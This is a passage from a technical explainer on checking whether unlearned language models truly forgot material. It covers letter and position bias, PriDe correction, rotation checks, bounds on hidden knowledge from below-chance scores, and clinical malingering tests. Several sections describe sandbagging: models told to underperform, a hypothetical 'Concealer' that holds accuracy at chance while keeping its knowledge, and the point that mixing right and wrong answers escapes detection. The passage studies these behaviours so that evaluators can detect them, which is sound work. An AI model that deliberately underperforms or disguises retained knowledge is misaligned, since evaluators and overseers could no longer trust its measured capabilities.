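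Simple remedies did little to reduce the bias. Telling GPT-3.5-turbo that the options had been shuffled and that it should consider them fairly left the spread at 6.1 points, and asking it to reason step by step reduced the spread only to 4.5. Replacing A to D with lower-case letters or numbers did not remove the bias either.

### PriDe, a correction that needs no answer key

Zheng and colleagues then treat the probability of a letter as the product of a prior over letters and a preference over contents:

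P(letter i | question, order) = prior(i | question) × preference(text under i | question) / Z,

where Z makes the four probabilities sum to 1. The formula rests on two assumptions: the model's view of each text doesn't depend on the order of the options, and its prior doesn't depend on which text stands where. The prior covers letter bias and position bias together, since letters and places move as a pair in an ordinary prompt. Correcting a score therefore doesn't require knowing which of the two is at work.

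In logarithms the product becomes a sum. Averaged over the four rotations, each letter has held every text once, so the texts contribute the same amount to every letter. Whatever difference remains between the letters comes from the prior. Their method, PriDe (debiasing with prior estimation), uses this as follows:

1. Take a small random sample of the questions, say 5%, and run each in all four rotations.
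2. For each sampled question, average the log-probability of each letter over the rotations, then turn the four averages back into probabilities that sum to 1. These are the question's prior.
3. Average the priors of all sampled questions into one global prior.
4. Run every other question once, in its original order, divide each letter's probability by its global prior, and choose the letter with the largest result.

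For the sampled questions themselves, the method averages each text's probability over the rotations and picks the highest. No step uses the correct answers.

In the invented example, A averages 3.25 over the rotations and the other letters average 0.25 each, which gives a prior of 87% for A and 4.3% for each of the others. For a new question whose correct answer is C, the observed probabilities for A, B, C and D are 81%, 4%, 11% and 4%. Dividing each by its prior gives about 0.93 for A, B and D and 2.5 for C, so the corrected answer is C.

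With a 5% sample, PriDe takes 1.15 times as much computation as an ordinary run, compared with four times for rotating every question. Averaged over the 20 models, it raised MMLU accuracy by 1.2 points, while full rotation raised it by 4.9. Full rotation also combines four imperfect predictions for each question, which can raise accuracy even for a model with no letter bias. PriDe mostly changed answers in which the model had little confidence, and the new answer was usually one of the model's original top two choices.

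Two of the models bear directly on chance scores. All figures are for MMLU, in per cent.

| Model | Ordinary score | PriDe, 5% sample | Full rotation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Falcon-7B | 24.7 | 27.0 | 33.3 |
| Falcon-7B-instruct | 25.0 | 28.1 | 34.4 |

Both models score at chance in an ordinary test and almost never give D when D is correct. Zheng and colleagues suspected that the two models were undertrained, but the rotated scores are far too high to be luck on a test as large as MMLU. Under the formula for knowledge that shows in the answers, a score of 33.3% corresponds to knowing the answers to about 11% of the questions. The ordinary score did not reveal this knowledge, even though nobody had tried to hide it.

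An evaluator without access to probabilities can estimate them by sampling. Zheng and colleagues drew 100 answers per prompt from GPT-3.5-turbo. In the invented example, 100 draws would contain about 11 Cs but only about four Bs and four Ds. If the bias were much stronger, letters other than the favored one would hardly ever appear, and sampling could not estimate their probabilities.

### What later work has found

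Newer and larger models are often less sensitive to the position of the correct answer. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test of moving the correct answer on eight models, from Qwen3-1.7B to GPT-5.2, and reported the gap between the best and worst positions. For direct answers to MMLU questions without worked examples in the prompt, the closest match to how WMDP is scored, the gap was 15.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B, 6.6 for Qwen3-8B and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. They attribute the smaller gaps to scale, but Qwen3-235B (12.1 points) and the 1.6-trillion-parameter DeepSeek-V4 (8.1) both had larger gaps than Qwen3-8B.

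The prompt affected the gap as much as the model did. Adding five worked examples raised Qwen3-1.7B's gap from 15.3 to 56.9 points, and asking it to reason step by step cut it to 5.1. Language also mattered. GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese, even with step-by-step reasoning. A model that gives steady results in one format may therefore not do so in another, so an unlearned model needs to be checked with the same prompt that produced its score.

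Zheng and colleagues' ranking of the two causes has not held in every study. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) moved the correct answer through all four places in legal questions and describes the bias as "positional first and token-dependent second". *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) varied labels and order separately in a model already trained with its method to reduce bias. On JudgeBench, a test of judging other models' answers, the model was consistent 79.0% of the time when only the labels changed and 45.5% when only the order changed. *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2024) suggests the opposite for small models. Many answered A to everything, and when the options were in random order, 11 of 13 stayed with the letter rather than the text. Which preference dominates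 seems to depend on the model and the questions.

### A model that underperforms by letter

A preference for a letter or position can also appear when a model is told to answer badly. Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, studied sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, in the same three small models he had earlier tested for below-chance scores. He gave Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini 2,000 ten-option questions on physics, law, psychology and economics. Each model answered every question under four conditions, which combined two instructions (do its best or underperform) with two option orders (original or rotated by a random number of places).

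Only Llama-3-8B complied to any real extent. Its accuracy fell from 38.0% to 21.7%, while the other two lost less than three points. Its letters also bunched together. Cacioli measured this with normalised entropy,

H = −Σ p_k log p_k / log m,

where p_k is the share of answers that go to letter k and m is the number of options. It is 1 if the model uses all letters equally and 0 if it uses only one. For Llama-3-8B, it fell from 0.972 to 0.681.

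Rotating the answer options hardly changed the pattern. When told to underperform, the model chose E for 51.2% of the questions in the original order and 49.9% after rotation, although the text beside E had changed in every question. It chose F or G for most of the rest. With rotated options, the model scored 4.3% when A was correct, 33.3% when F was, and 72.1% when E was, which was far better than it had done when trying to answer correctly.

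Cacioli had preregistered a stricter criterion, which the results failed. To count as following the position, the model had to give the same letter under both orders for more than half of the questions. It did so for 37.3%. For 19.7% it followed the text to its new letter, and for 43.0% it did neither. He calls the result ambiguous and argues that the 50% threshold was badly chosen, because reordering the options changes the whole input and can shift the model's answer from E to F or G. The letter shares only partly support his argument. If the model had drawn its letters independently from those shares each time, about 31% would have matched, so 37.3% is weak evidence that its two answers to a given question are linked.

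The 72.1% also shows that the content of the options still affected the model's choices. The model chose E for about half of all rotated questions, but E was correct for only roughly a tenth of them. The model must therefore have chosen E about 47% of the time when E was wrong, compared with 72.1% when it was right. A model that chose by letter alone would have had the same rate in both cases. The instruction to underperform thus gave the model a strong preference for E without cancelling its knowledge, much like the bonus for A in the invented example.

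Cacioli's study examined one compliant model under an explicit instruction, not after unlearning. Rotating the answer texts changes each text's letter and position together, so it can't show whether the model favoured the letter E or the fifth position.

### What unlearned models choose

For unlearned language models, direct evidence is scarce. There seems to be no published letter histogram (a count of how often the model gives each letter) for one under ordinary four-option letter scoring on WMDP. The nearest thing comes from the *Leak@k* test with "I don't know" as a fifth choice, in which Zephyr-7B spread its answers to WMDP biology questions as follows:

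| Model | A | B | C | D | E: "I don't know" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 23.2% | 19.6% | 23.3% | 21.5% | 12.4% |
| After RMU | 9.6% | 8.6% | 10.0% | 9.3% | 62.5% |
| After NPO | 1.3% | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.4% | 94.2% |

NPO (negative preference optimisation) trains a model to give the forget-set texts a lower probability than the base model did. The resulting model scored 26% on four-option questions, and sampling many answers per question instead of taking the most probable one did not raise the score. *Leak@k* attributes both results to overly aggressive forgetting that disrupts answer selection.

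After RMU, the answers that remain among A to D are spread almost evenly, so the model shows no obvious preference among them. But *Leak@k* used text scoring, which is the wrong method for detecting a preference for a letter. An RMU model could spread its answers evenly in this table and still answer C to every question under letter scoring. After NPO, D is more common than the other three, but on very few questions.

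The results in the last column may reflect the fifth option's position or wording rather than an admission of ignorance by the unlearned models. Neither method trains a model to say that it doesn't know. The fifth option was always last, and it is a stock phrase, to which a damaged model might assign a higher probability than to a technical term.

*Unlearners Can Lie*, which also adds an "I don't know" option to questions from the forget set, controls for this by replacing that option with an irrelevant sentence about liking the weather in California. If a model chooses "I don't know" for its meaning, it should choose it far more often than the irrelevant sentence. A further control places the extra option at random among positions A to E. Models trained with several methods from the gradient-ascent family, which includes NPO, chose "I don't know" very often when its position was fixed, but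 their rates dropped towards chance when the position varied. This suggests that the option's position or format, rather than its meaning, led to the choice. *Leak@k* reports no such control, so its figures of 94.2% and 62.5% show a strong preference for the fifth option but not the reason for it.

Image classifiers give a more direct demonstration of how little it takes to make a model appear to forget. A classifier's last layer computes a score for each class k from the features φ(x) of an image x:

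z_k = w_k · φ(x) + b_k.

The output bias b_k is a constant that raises or lowers the class's score for every image alike. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning*, subtracted a fixed amount from the biases of the classes to be forgotten and changed nothing else. They call this BiasShift and use it as a diagnostic, not as a serious unlearning method. With one class to forget, the results were:

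| Image set | Accuracy on forgotten class | Accuracy on the other classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.20% → 0.00% | 95.53% → 96.14% |
| CIFAR-100 | 76.00% → 0.00% | 76.49% → 76.56% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 52.0% → 0.00% | 65.18% → 65.26% |

By the usual measures this is perfect unlearning, but the network still has everything it learned about the class, and adding the constant back would restore its performance on the class.

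In a classifier, the class label is itself the answer, so lowering its score takes accuracy on that class to zero. In a multiple-choice test, adding a constant bonus to one letter takes accuracy to the share of questions with that letter as the answer, or about 25%. A reader who expects chance-level accuracy after unlearning would therefore see the classifier result as a failure and the multiple-choice result as a success, even though both come from shifting an output score.

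However, an unusually low output bias doesn't prove suppression. During ordinary training, every example lowers the biases of all classes except the correct one. A class that never appears is never the correct one, so its bias keeps falling. The same paper found that a classifier retrained from scratch without three classes also had low biases for them, though it had never learned them. Likewise, a strong preference for a letter or position doesn't by itself show that an unlearned language model knows the answers. The evaluator has to remove the preference and measure the accuracy that remains.

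### The checks to run

An evaluator can make a letter histogram from the existing answers. The evaluator counts how often the base model and the unlearned model choose each letter under the same prompt, compares both sets of counts with the answer key and calculates the entropy. *PageRecall* (2026), a paper on answering questions from scientific literature, shows why the letters are worth counting even when accuracy looks unremarkable. Its system scored 84% on 50 questions but chose A 8 times, B 8, C 12 and D 22. Choosing again using reordered options changed four answers, all to correct ones, and raised the score to 92%. The entropy of the original letters was about 0.93, so entropy can be close to 1 even when a system has a meaningful preference for one letter.

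If the entropy of the unlearned model's answer letters is far below the base model's, a preference for certain letters or positions is determining many of its answers, and the 25% accuracy is very weak evidence about its knowledge. If the letters are evenly spread, no single letter is responsible for the score. The model may still know the answers, though, since the Concealer's letters are evenly spread too.

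The next check is accuracy by the position of the correct answer. The simplest version runs the whole test four times, with the correct text in a different position each time. If a model chooses only by letter or position, its accuracy with the answer in a given position equals the share of questions on which it picks that position. Its four accuracies therefore add up to 100% and average 25%, even if they differ widely from one another. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, the model Nova Pro received 400 sets of options without their questions. Its four accuracies added up to 108.5%, an average of 27.1%, which is not detectably different from chance.

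The evaluator should also compare how often the model picks each letter when that letter is the right answer and when it isn't. If the two rates are equal for every letter, the model's choices contain no information about the right answer. If the model picks A more often when A is right but picks D less often when D is right, the two effects can cancel in overall accuracy, as Patchy's two halves do.

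Rotation with averaged log-probabilities is the most informative of these checks because it can recover knowledge that never shows in the chosen letters. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* reports that WMDP's biology options include phrases such as "All of the above" and "Both A and B", and that gemma-2b-it tended to choose such options regardless of the others. After a rotation, "Both A and B" refers to different texts and may no longer be correct, so the evaluator should rewrite questions with such options or leave them out.

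If accuracy after rotation stays within the range expected from guessing, a fixed preference for a letter or position was probably not hiding much information. If accuracy rises clearly above 25%, the model still has information that distinguishes the text of the correct options. That information may be knowledge of the subject or a cue in the options, which rotation doesn't remove. The base model should be tested the same way, because averaging four readings can raise its score too.

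Reversing the option labels can show whether a model prefers a letter or a position. The evaluator keeps the answer texts in place but labels them D, C, B, A from top to bottom. Suppose the model originally favoured A, the top option. If it now favours the bottom option, which is labelled A, it has a letter bias. If it still favours the top option, now labelled D, it has a position bias. A mixture is possible. The result helps to explain an odd score and to predict how it would change under another prompt, but it doesn't show whether the model knows the answers.

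When a full rotation takes too much compute, PriDe gives a corrected accuracy for little more compute than one run. The evaluator should estimate the prior on questions from the forget set, because the model's preferences may be different there after unlearning. RMU, for example, mainly affects hazardous text, so the model may have one set of preferences on MMLU and another on WMDP. Zheng and colleagues found that priors carry over fairly well between ordinary subjects, and *SCOPE* (2025) estimates a model's position preferences from prompts with no content. After unlearning, neither a prior from other subjects nor one from contentless prompts is a safe substitute for one estimated on the forget set.

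An evaluator who has some correct answers can also train a correction. Liu and colleagues trained a linear classifier on half of the questions to predict the correct answer from the unlearned model's output logits, then tested it on the other half. Such a classifier can learn to discount a constant bonus for A, so it would solve the invented example.

If the corrected accuracy were 40%, for example, that would mean the original 25% came largely from a preference for certain letters or positions, and that the model can identify the right answer to about a fifth of the questions, whether from knowledge or from cues in the options. A corrected accuracy that stays near 25% rules out a simple letter or position bias as the explanation, but the model could still be like the Concealer, which can give all four options equal probability in every order.

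## When a below-chance score shows knowledge of the answers

A student who gets 5 of 100 true-or-false questions right knows about as much as one who gets 95 right, because anyone can recover nearly all the answers by reversing the student's choices. Ignorance would have produced a score near 50. The same reasoning applies to a language model that scores reliably below 25% on a four-option test:

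1. If a model's answers are unrelated to which option is correct, its expected accuracy on a test with a shuffled key is 25%.
2. This model scores below 25% by more than luck allows.
3. Its answers therefore depend on which option is correct.
4. They can only do so if the model has some information that sets the correct option apart from the others.

The argument requires a shuffled answer key and a significance test, but it doesn't require the model to intend anything. The information in step 4 could be a cue in the wording of the options instead of knowledge of the subject. As *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) points out, a single wrong answer may hide knowledge or reflect its absence. Only the count of wrong answers over many questions can distinguish these cases.

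### Forced-choice tests for feigned impairment

Clinical psychologists have used this argument for about half a century to detect malingering (feigning or exaggerating an impairment for gain, such as compensation). Pankratz, Fausti and Peed described a forced-choice test for feigned deafness in 1975. In tests of this kind, the examiner plays a sound on half the trials and asks each time whether there was one. A deaf person can only guess and will be right about half the time, while a hearing person who pretends to be deaf tends to do worse.

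Pankratz extended the method to feigned memory loss in 1983, and Hiscock and Hiscock refined it in 1989. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019), in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*, describe a case from the Hiscocks' work. A patient had to memorise a five-digit number and, after a delay, pick it out from two alternatives. The patient did three blocks of 24 trials, with delays of 5, 10 and 15 seconds. The task was so easy that a five-year-old scored above chance in all three blocks. The patient scored at chance in the first block and below chance in the other two. (With 24 trials, someone who guesses gets 12 right on average, and 7 or fewer only about 3% of the time.) The longer delays made the task look harder without making it harder, so the Hiscocks suggested that malingerers fail more often when a test seems more difficult.

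Tombaugh's Test of Memory Malingering (1996) uses the same design. According to *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts*, examinees see 50 line drawings, then see each one beside a new drawing and say which they saw before. Someone with no memory of the drawings would get about 25 right. The probability of getting 15 or fewer by guessing is about 0.3%, so a score of 15 is strong evidence that the examinee recognised some of the drawings and chose the new ones instead.

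Examiners also use forced-choice questions with defendants who claim to have forgotten a crime. *The Detection of Malingered Amnesia* describes questions about details from police reports, each offering the true answer and at least one plausible wrong answer. A defendant who scores well below chance most likely knows the true answers and is avoiding them.

*A Retrospective Analysis of Rates of Malingering in a Forensic Psychiatry Practice* (2025) calls below-chance scores the best determinant of malingering. They are strong evidence because honest people rarely produce them, and the examiner can calculate in advance how rarely. With a 5% threshold, at most one in twenty people who guess will score below it, and people with some real memory will do so even less often.

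But many malingerers never score that low. Orthey and colleagues report that testing in laboratory studies detects 40% to 60% of people told to feign an impairment and clears about 95% of genuine performers. Roughly 40% of feigners say they chose wrong answers on purpose. Another 45% to 50% mixed right and wrong answers to look as if they were guessing. Introducing his own tests of language models, Cacioli notes that below-chance scores are rare outside the laboratory, even among people who feign.

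Tests also differ in how often people score below chance on them. *Rates of below-chance performance in forced-choice symptom validity tests* (Greve, Binder and Bianchini, 2009) compared three tests on 1,032 people with claims such as brain injury or chronic pain. Below-chance scores were least common on Tombaugh's test. They were more common on sections that seemed harder than on those that seemed easier, and using several tests identified more people than using one.

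Clinicians therefore suspect malingering at scores of 45 or less on the later trials of Tombaugh's test, not just at scores below 25, because even people with real impairments usually score above 45. Setting this threshold requires knowing how genuinely impaired people score. There is no equivalent comparison for an unlearned model unless someone builds a model that never learned the material.

### How much knowledge a low score implies

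Suppose a model knows the answers to a share k of the questions. On those, it avoids the right answer with probability v, and it guesses on the rest. Its expected accuracy on a four-option test is

a = k(1 − v) + (1 − k)/4 = ¼ + k(¾ − v).

The second form shows that accuracy falls below 25% only if v is greater than ¾. When v is exactly ¾, accuracy is 25% for every k, which is how the Concealer hides complete knowledge.

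| Probability of avoiding a known answer | Knows 10% | Knows 50% | Knows 100% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 32.5% | 62.5% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 27.5% | 37.5% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.9 | 23.5% | 17.5% | 10% |
| 1 | 22.5% | 12.5% | 0% |

An evaluator sees the accuracy but not k or v. Still, a score p below 25% sets a minimum for k. Avoidance lowers the score most when it is perfect, so setting v = 1 gives the smallest possible share:

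k ≥ 1 − 4p.

A score of 14% thus implies that the model knows at least 44% of the answers. If it avoids known answers only 90% of the time, it knows about 73% (0.11/0.15). An evaluator should also allow for luck by using the upper end of the confidence interval. For a score of 14% on 1,273 questions, the upper end is 15.9%, which lowers the minimum to about 36%.

With m options, the bound becomes k ≥ 1 − mp. Someone who gets 15 of 50 right on Tombaugh's two-option test must have recognised at least about 20 drawings, since guessing on the other 30 would give about 15 correct answers.

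*LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) uses the same kind of formula for scores above chance. It takes true-or-false questions that a model declined to answer when "Unknown" was an option, and asks them again without that option. If the model knows the answers to a share α of these questions and guesses on the rest, then α = 2P − 1, where P is its accuracy. Across six combinations of model and dataset, accuracy ranged from 52.5% to 83.4%, which corresponds to an α of about 5% to 67%.

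Avoiding the right answer takes less knowledge than giving it, so a question can count as "known" below chance even if the model can't identify the right answer. Suppose a model can rule out one wrong option on every question but can't tell the other three apart. If it always chooses the option it has ruled out, it scores 0%, and the formula gives k = 100%. If it tried to answer correctly, it would guess among the other three and score only 33%. Below chance, k is therefore the share of questions on which the model has some useful information about the answer.

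A very low score reveals less about the answers as the number of options grows. With two options, 0% accuracy reveals every correct answer, which is the full 1 bit of information per question. With four, each wrong choice rules out one option and leaves three, so it provides log₂ 4 − log₂ 3, or about 0.415, of the 2 bits needed to identify the answer. With ten, it provides only about 0.15 of 3.32 bits.

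An attacker who sees only the chosen letters gains little from a model that avoids the correct answer only some of the time. If the attacker discards the model's choice and picks at random among the other three options, the expected accuracy is (1 − p)/3, where p is the model's accuracy. For a model that scores 14%, that is 28.7%, compared with 25% for random guessing. Below-chance accuracy can therefore be strong evidence that a model has information, even though its answers reveal very little of it.

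### Unlearning that pushes the right answer down

Some unlearning methods could cause answer avoidance. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training and makes the forget-set text less probable. NPO also lowers the text's probability, but slows the decline as training goes on. Neither method has a term that stops the decline at the probability that a model that never saw the text would assign to it.

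Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, taught small models invented facts, unlearned some of them, and compared the resulting models with reference models trained without those facts. Gradient ascent and NPO made the unlearned facts far less probable than they were in the reference models, even after a search over 32 settings.

*Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) found a similar pattern with invented people and their birth cities. One experiment applied NPO to only the upper layers of GPT-2 Small, which guaranteed that the lower layers still encoded the facts. A model that had never been trained on these people gave the true city an average log-probability of −9.0 nats, while the two unlearned models gave it −46 and −28 nats. A drop of one nat divides a probability by about 2.7. General damage accounts for part of such drops, since unlearning also lowered the true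 city's probability for people no model had been trained on.

Despite this, Kaleem's two models did not score below chance. Guessing among 12 cities gives 8.3%, and both models ranked the true city first 14.6% of the time. NPO had presumably made the other cities improbable as well. A multiple-choice score falls below chance only when the right answer becomes less probable than the wrong ones, so a low probability for the right answer is not enough.

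Kaleem cites a figure of 2.82 nats from Yang and Yeung as independent support, but that figure supports the opposite conclusion. The models it describes gave the supposedly forgotten facts a higher probability than a model that never learned them did, at least in wordings that unlearning had not used. For methods that train directly on the text, including gradient ascent and NPO, 77% to 87% of the resulting models still showed knowledge in new wordings. A model might therefore avoid an answer when a question is phrased one way but give it when the phrasing changes.

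Training a model on wrong answers is a more direct way to make it avoid the right ones. Deeb and Roger tested a method that trains the model to predict a separate false statement for each incorrect option of a question. With four options, anyone who knows which three are wrong can find the right answer by elimination. A model that learned the false statements perfectly would rank the right answer last and score 0%. In practice, this method lowered accuracy less than RMU or gradient difference (gradient ascent on the forget set, combined with ordinary training on other text).

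*Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) describes a yes-or-no test for this effect. The evaluator asks the model separately about the true answer, wrong answers from the unlearning data, and wrong answers absent from it. A model that has lost the fact should be unsure about all of them or answer that it doesn't know. If it confidently rejects the true answer but is unsure about the wrong answers absent from the unlearning data, it still has information about which answer is true.

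Such a model also does not meet Deeb and Roger's definition of removal, because its weights still contain information about the answer. In their example of the World Health Organization, suppose unlearning makes the model choose 1949 when the true year is 1948, and 1948 when it is 1949. Anyone who knows the method can then reverse the model's choice and recover the date. The weights carry one bit about the founding year, as they would if the model answered correctly.

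### Reported scores below chance

Unlearning papers seldom report forced-choice scores significantly below chance, and even fewer test whether a score is. Liu and colleagues presented a score of 20.6% on economics questions as perfect unlearning, but it may be significantly below chance. It would be in a one-sided test with more than about 260 questions, and MMLU has several hundred on economics. However, a model could also score this low by favoring one letter if the answer key was not shuffled.

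In *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, Chen, Wen and colleagues (2026) unlearn profiles of fictitious people from models that handle both images and text. They count unlearning as successful if the model ranks the right answer neither consistently first nor consistently last among the options, because consistently ranking it last would be "reversible anti-knowledge".

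The paper's main method also trains the model to refuse questions about the forgotten people. With refusals allowed, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 5.00%, which isn't evidence by itself that it avoided correct answers, since refusals could explain the low score. When it had to choose an option, it scored 15.83%, or 19 correct answers out of 120. The probability of getting 19 or fewer right by guessing is about 1.1%. The formula implies that the model knew the answers to at least 37% of the questions, but with so few questions, the true minimum could be as low as about 10%.

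A version trained without the part of the objective that protects other knowledge scored 8.33%, or 10 out of 120. Guessing would produce a score that low about three times in a million. But this version also refused every question about the people it was meant to remember, so it was badly damaged and may have chosen its answer letters in an odd way.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the main model's low score gives an attacker no detectable advantage. Discarding the model's first choice and guessing among the rest yields 28%. Always choosing the option at whichever of the model's ranks was most often correct yields 30%, which is not significant after correcting for choosing the best of four ranks. Both are weak tests of whether the model's answers depend on the answer key. Even if the true accuracy after discarding the first choice were 28%, 120 questions would be far too few to distinguish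 it from 25%.

Their better evidence comes from rotating the options. Accuracy averaged 27.71% over four orders, which together put each right answer in every position once. If the original order was one of the four, the other three averaged 31.7%. A model that recognised the right answers and avoided them should have scored below chance in every order. The 15.83% score on the original order therefore probably reflects where the right answers were in those lists.

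### A score that peaks at 25%

If accuracy below chance can reveal knowledge, a forgetting score should not keep rising as accuracy falls. An informal proposal for an unlearning benchmark based on MMLU gives full marks at 25% and takes marks off on both sides. For accuracy x, the score is the smaller of two numbers:

S(x) = min( (1 − x)/0.75, x/0.25 ).

This score equals 1 at x = 25% and 0 at both 0% and 100%. A model with 14% accuracy gets 0.56, and so does a model with 58% accuracy. *EvoMU* scores forgetting as 1 minus accuracy, which would give the same two models 0.86 and 0.42.

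S is 1 minus the smallest share of the answers a model could know, given its accuracy x. Above chance, a model that gives every answer it knows and guesses on the rest knows a share (x − 0.25)/0.75, so S is (1 − x)/0.75. Below chance, the smallest share is 1 − 4x, so S is x/0.25. Accuracies of 14% and 58% get the same score because each implies that the model knows at least 44% of the answers.

Since S uses the minimum, it gives the Concealer full marks. It also penalises random deviations from 25% accuracy, lowering S by 0.04 for each percentage point below and about 0.013 for each point above. On 1,273 questions, a model with no knowledge would score about 0.97 on average, so a difference of a few hundredths between two methods means little. An evaluator could avoid most of this penalty by giving full marks to any accuracy within the range expected from guessing.

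The peak is also in the wrong place if a model that never learned the material would score, say, 30% on the same questions. That model would get 0.93, even though it knows exactly as little about the material as a model should after unlearning.

### Models told to fail

Cacioli's pilot study, *Below-Chance Blindness*, tested whether the clinical method detects language models that underperform on purpose. He fixed the design and the criterion for success in advance. He tested 12 combinations of model and subject, each on 500 questions under four kinds of instruction, for 24,000 trials in total. In the main condition, he told the models that they were being evaluated and asked them to deliberately underperform and act like much weaker models. The method would pass if at least 3 of the 12 combinations scored significantly below chance, which is 10% on these ten-option questions.

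None did. In a separate condition, he told the models to choose the option least likely to be correct, using about 167 questions per subject. Each cell in the table gives accuracy, in per cent, under an ordinary instruction, when told to underperform, and when told to choose the least likely option:

| Model | Physics | Law | Psychology | Economics |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 33.8 / 26.8 / 3.0 | 30.0 / 30.6 / 12.0 | 63.2 / 61.6 / 5.4 | 54.6 / 54.8 / 2.4 |
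| Llama-3-8B | 27.4 / 16.6 / 10.8 | 26.4 / 15.6 / 15.1 | 57.6 / 41.8 / 34.3 | 49.2 / 30.0 / 24.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 25.7 / 22.4 / 5.4 | 27.4 / 23.8 / 8.4 | 62.6 / 60.4 / 3.0 | 52.2 / 51.2 / 3.0 |

Qwen and Phi could avoid correct answers when the instruction explained how. Cacioli writes that their low scores would remain significant after a correction for testing many combinations. With about 167 questions per score, only the four scores of 3.0% or less remain significant. The two scores of 5.4% each have a p-value of about 0.025, and the law scores are consistent with guessing.

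Qwen's 2.4% in economics also shows why avoiding the right answer takes less knowledge than giving it. With ten options, the formula implies that the model had information on at least 76% of the questions, yet it answered only 54.6% correctly when it tried to get them right. To avoid the right answer, it only had to identify one of the nine wrong options and choose it.

A general instruction to underperform did not make these models use that ability. It had little effect on Qwen and Phi, which repeated their ordinary answers to roughly 60% to 90% of the questions, depending on the subject. Llama-3-8B followed it, but largely by favouring a few letters, as Cacioli confirmed in his follow-up. Llama-3-8B didn't score significantly below chance even when told to choose the least likely option. The general instruction may have contributed to the null result, since a much weaker model would score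 close to chance, and so would a good imitation of one.

Cacioli's models were small. A more capable model told to fail might avoid right answers, but it might also mix right and wrong ones, as nearly half of the human feigners did. Orthey and colleagues had 73 students feign red-green colour blindness by mixing right and wrong answers over 100 trials. In the standard version of the test, the students' total scores looked like guessing, but switching between right and wrong too often helped to identify some of them as feigning. This pattern is unlikely to help detect feigning by a language model that receives each question in a separate prompt, because the model can't see its previous answers.

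Unlearning can produce the same mixture without any instruction, especially if a developer tunes a method until accuracy reaches 25%. A smaller amount of hidden knowledge can also go unnoticed, even if the model avoids every right answer it knows. Suppose it knows the answers to 100 of the 1,273 WMDP biology questions, gets all of those wrong and guesses on the rest. It would get about 293 questions right, or 23.0%, which is within the range expected from guessing alone.

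## Ruling out other causes of a below-chance score

Suppose an unlearned model gets 150 of 1,000 four-option questions right. Its 15% score is more than seven standard errors below the 25% expected from guessing, so luck does not explain it. If the cause is answer avoidance, the bound k ≥ 1 − 4p implies the model knows at least 400 of the answers. But a model that knows none of them can also get 150 right because of the scoring, the questions or the unlearning.

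### Unreadable answers and uneven keys

The simplest explanation is that the scoring program counted unreadable answers as wrong. If a model guesses on 600 of 1,000 four-choice questions and refuses or writes gibberish on the other 400, it gets about 150 right and scores about 15%, below the 25% expected by chance.

A readable, correct answer can also be marked wrong because of its format. *TriEval* (2026) asked models to reply with only a single letter. Claude Haiku wrote a full sentence that named the correct letter and explained why it was correct, and the evaluation marked the answer incorrect.

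Chen and colleagues ran a control in which they left the base model's weights unchanged and told it to answer every question with "I don't know". It scored 0% on 120 questions. Applying the bound to that score would wrongly suggest that the model knew every answer. When the model had to pick a letter, it got 43.3% right. The model did have knowledge, but only the 43.3% is evidence of it, because an ignorant model given the same instruction would also have scored 0%.

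Calculating accuracy on the readable answers alone, or scoring by letter, tests whether unreadable answers explain the low score. Sometimes this rules that explanation out. Jang and colleagues found that after unlearning with ELM, about 90% of the answers were in the right format, but accuracy was still only around 30%.

A letter bias can also push a score below chance if the favoured letter is rarely the correct answer. A model that always answers D gets only 150 questions right if D is correct for only 150. In Cacioli's first experiment, telling Llama-3-8B to underperform in physics raised its accuracy by 32.7 points on questions whose correct answer was E, its favourite letter, and lowered it by 22.7 points where the answer was A. A key with many As would have made the model look much worse at physics than a key with many Es. If this is the cause, the low score disappears when the options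 are rotated.

### Distractors that attract

Shuffling and rotation don't help if the model prefers the text of a wrong option. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 questions include a popular misconception as a wrong option, and the model always chooses it and guesses on the other 600 questions. It again gets 150 right. Its choices depend on which option is correct, but only because the test writer put the misconception among the wrong ones. The model can score this low by having learned the misconceptions, even if it never learned the correct answers.

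The best-known example is TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) used it to test GPT-3 and other models of the time. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 model wrote only "You smash a mirror," while the largest wrote that you will have seven years of bad luck.

In the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, Lin and colleagues calculated the probability a model gave each true and false reference answer, then scored the model by the share of the total that went to the true ones. Most models scored below chance, and the larger ones did worse. The answers had no option letters, so letter bias can't explain the result. Lin and colleagues attribute much of it to imitative falsehoods, which are false statements that models find probable because people often write them. A larger model learns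 its training text better, including the false statements in it.

To test whether the form of the questions was confusing the models, they also changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia. Larger models did better on these matched questions. Rewording the original questions changed the scores little.

The trend towards worse scores has since ended. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA*, an update from the benchmark's creators, reports that the highest-scoring models are now often the most capable ones, and that even models with only pretraining seem to improve with size. *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested recent models on 238 questions from MC1, the version of TruthfulQA with one correct option per question. Without worked examples, Gemma-4-E2B scored 55.0%, Gemma-4-26B-A4B 79.4% and Qwen3-8B 96.2%. Random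 guessing on the full MC1 set would score 22.6%, according to *Scaling Language Models* (2021). TruthfulQA is therefore a historical example of attraction, since strong models no longer fail it.

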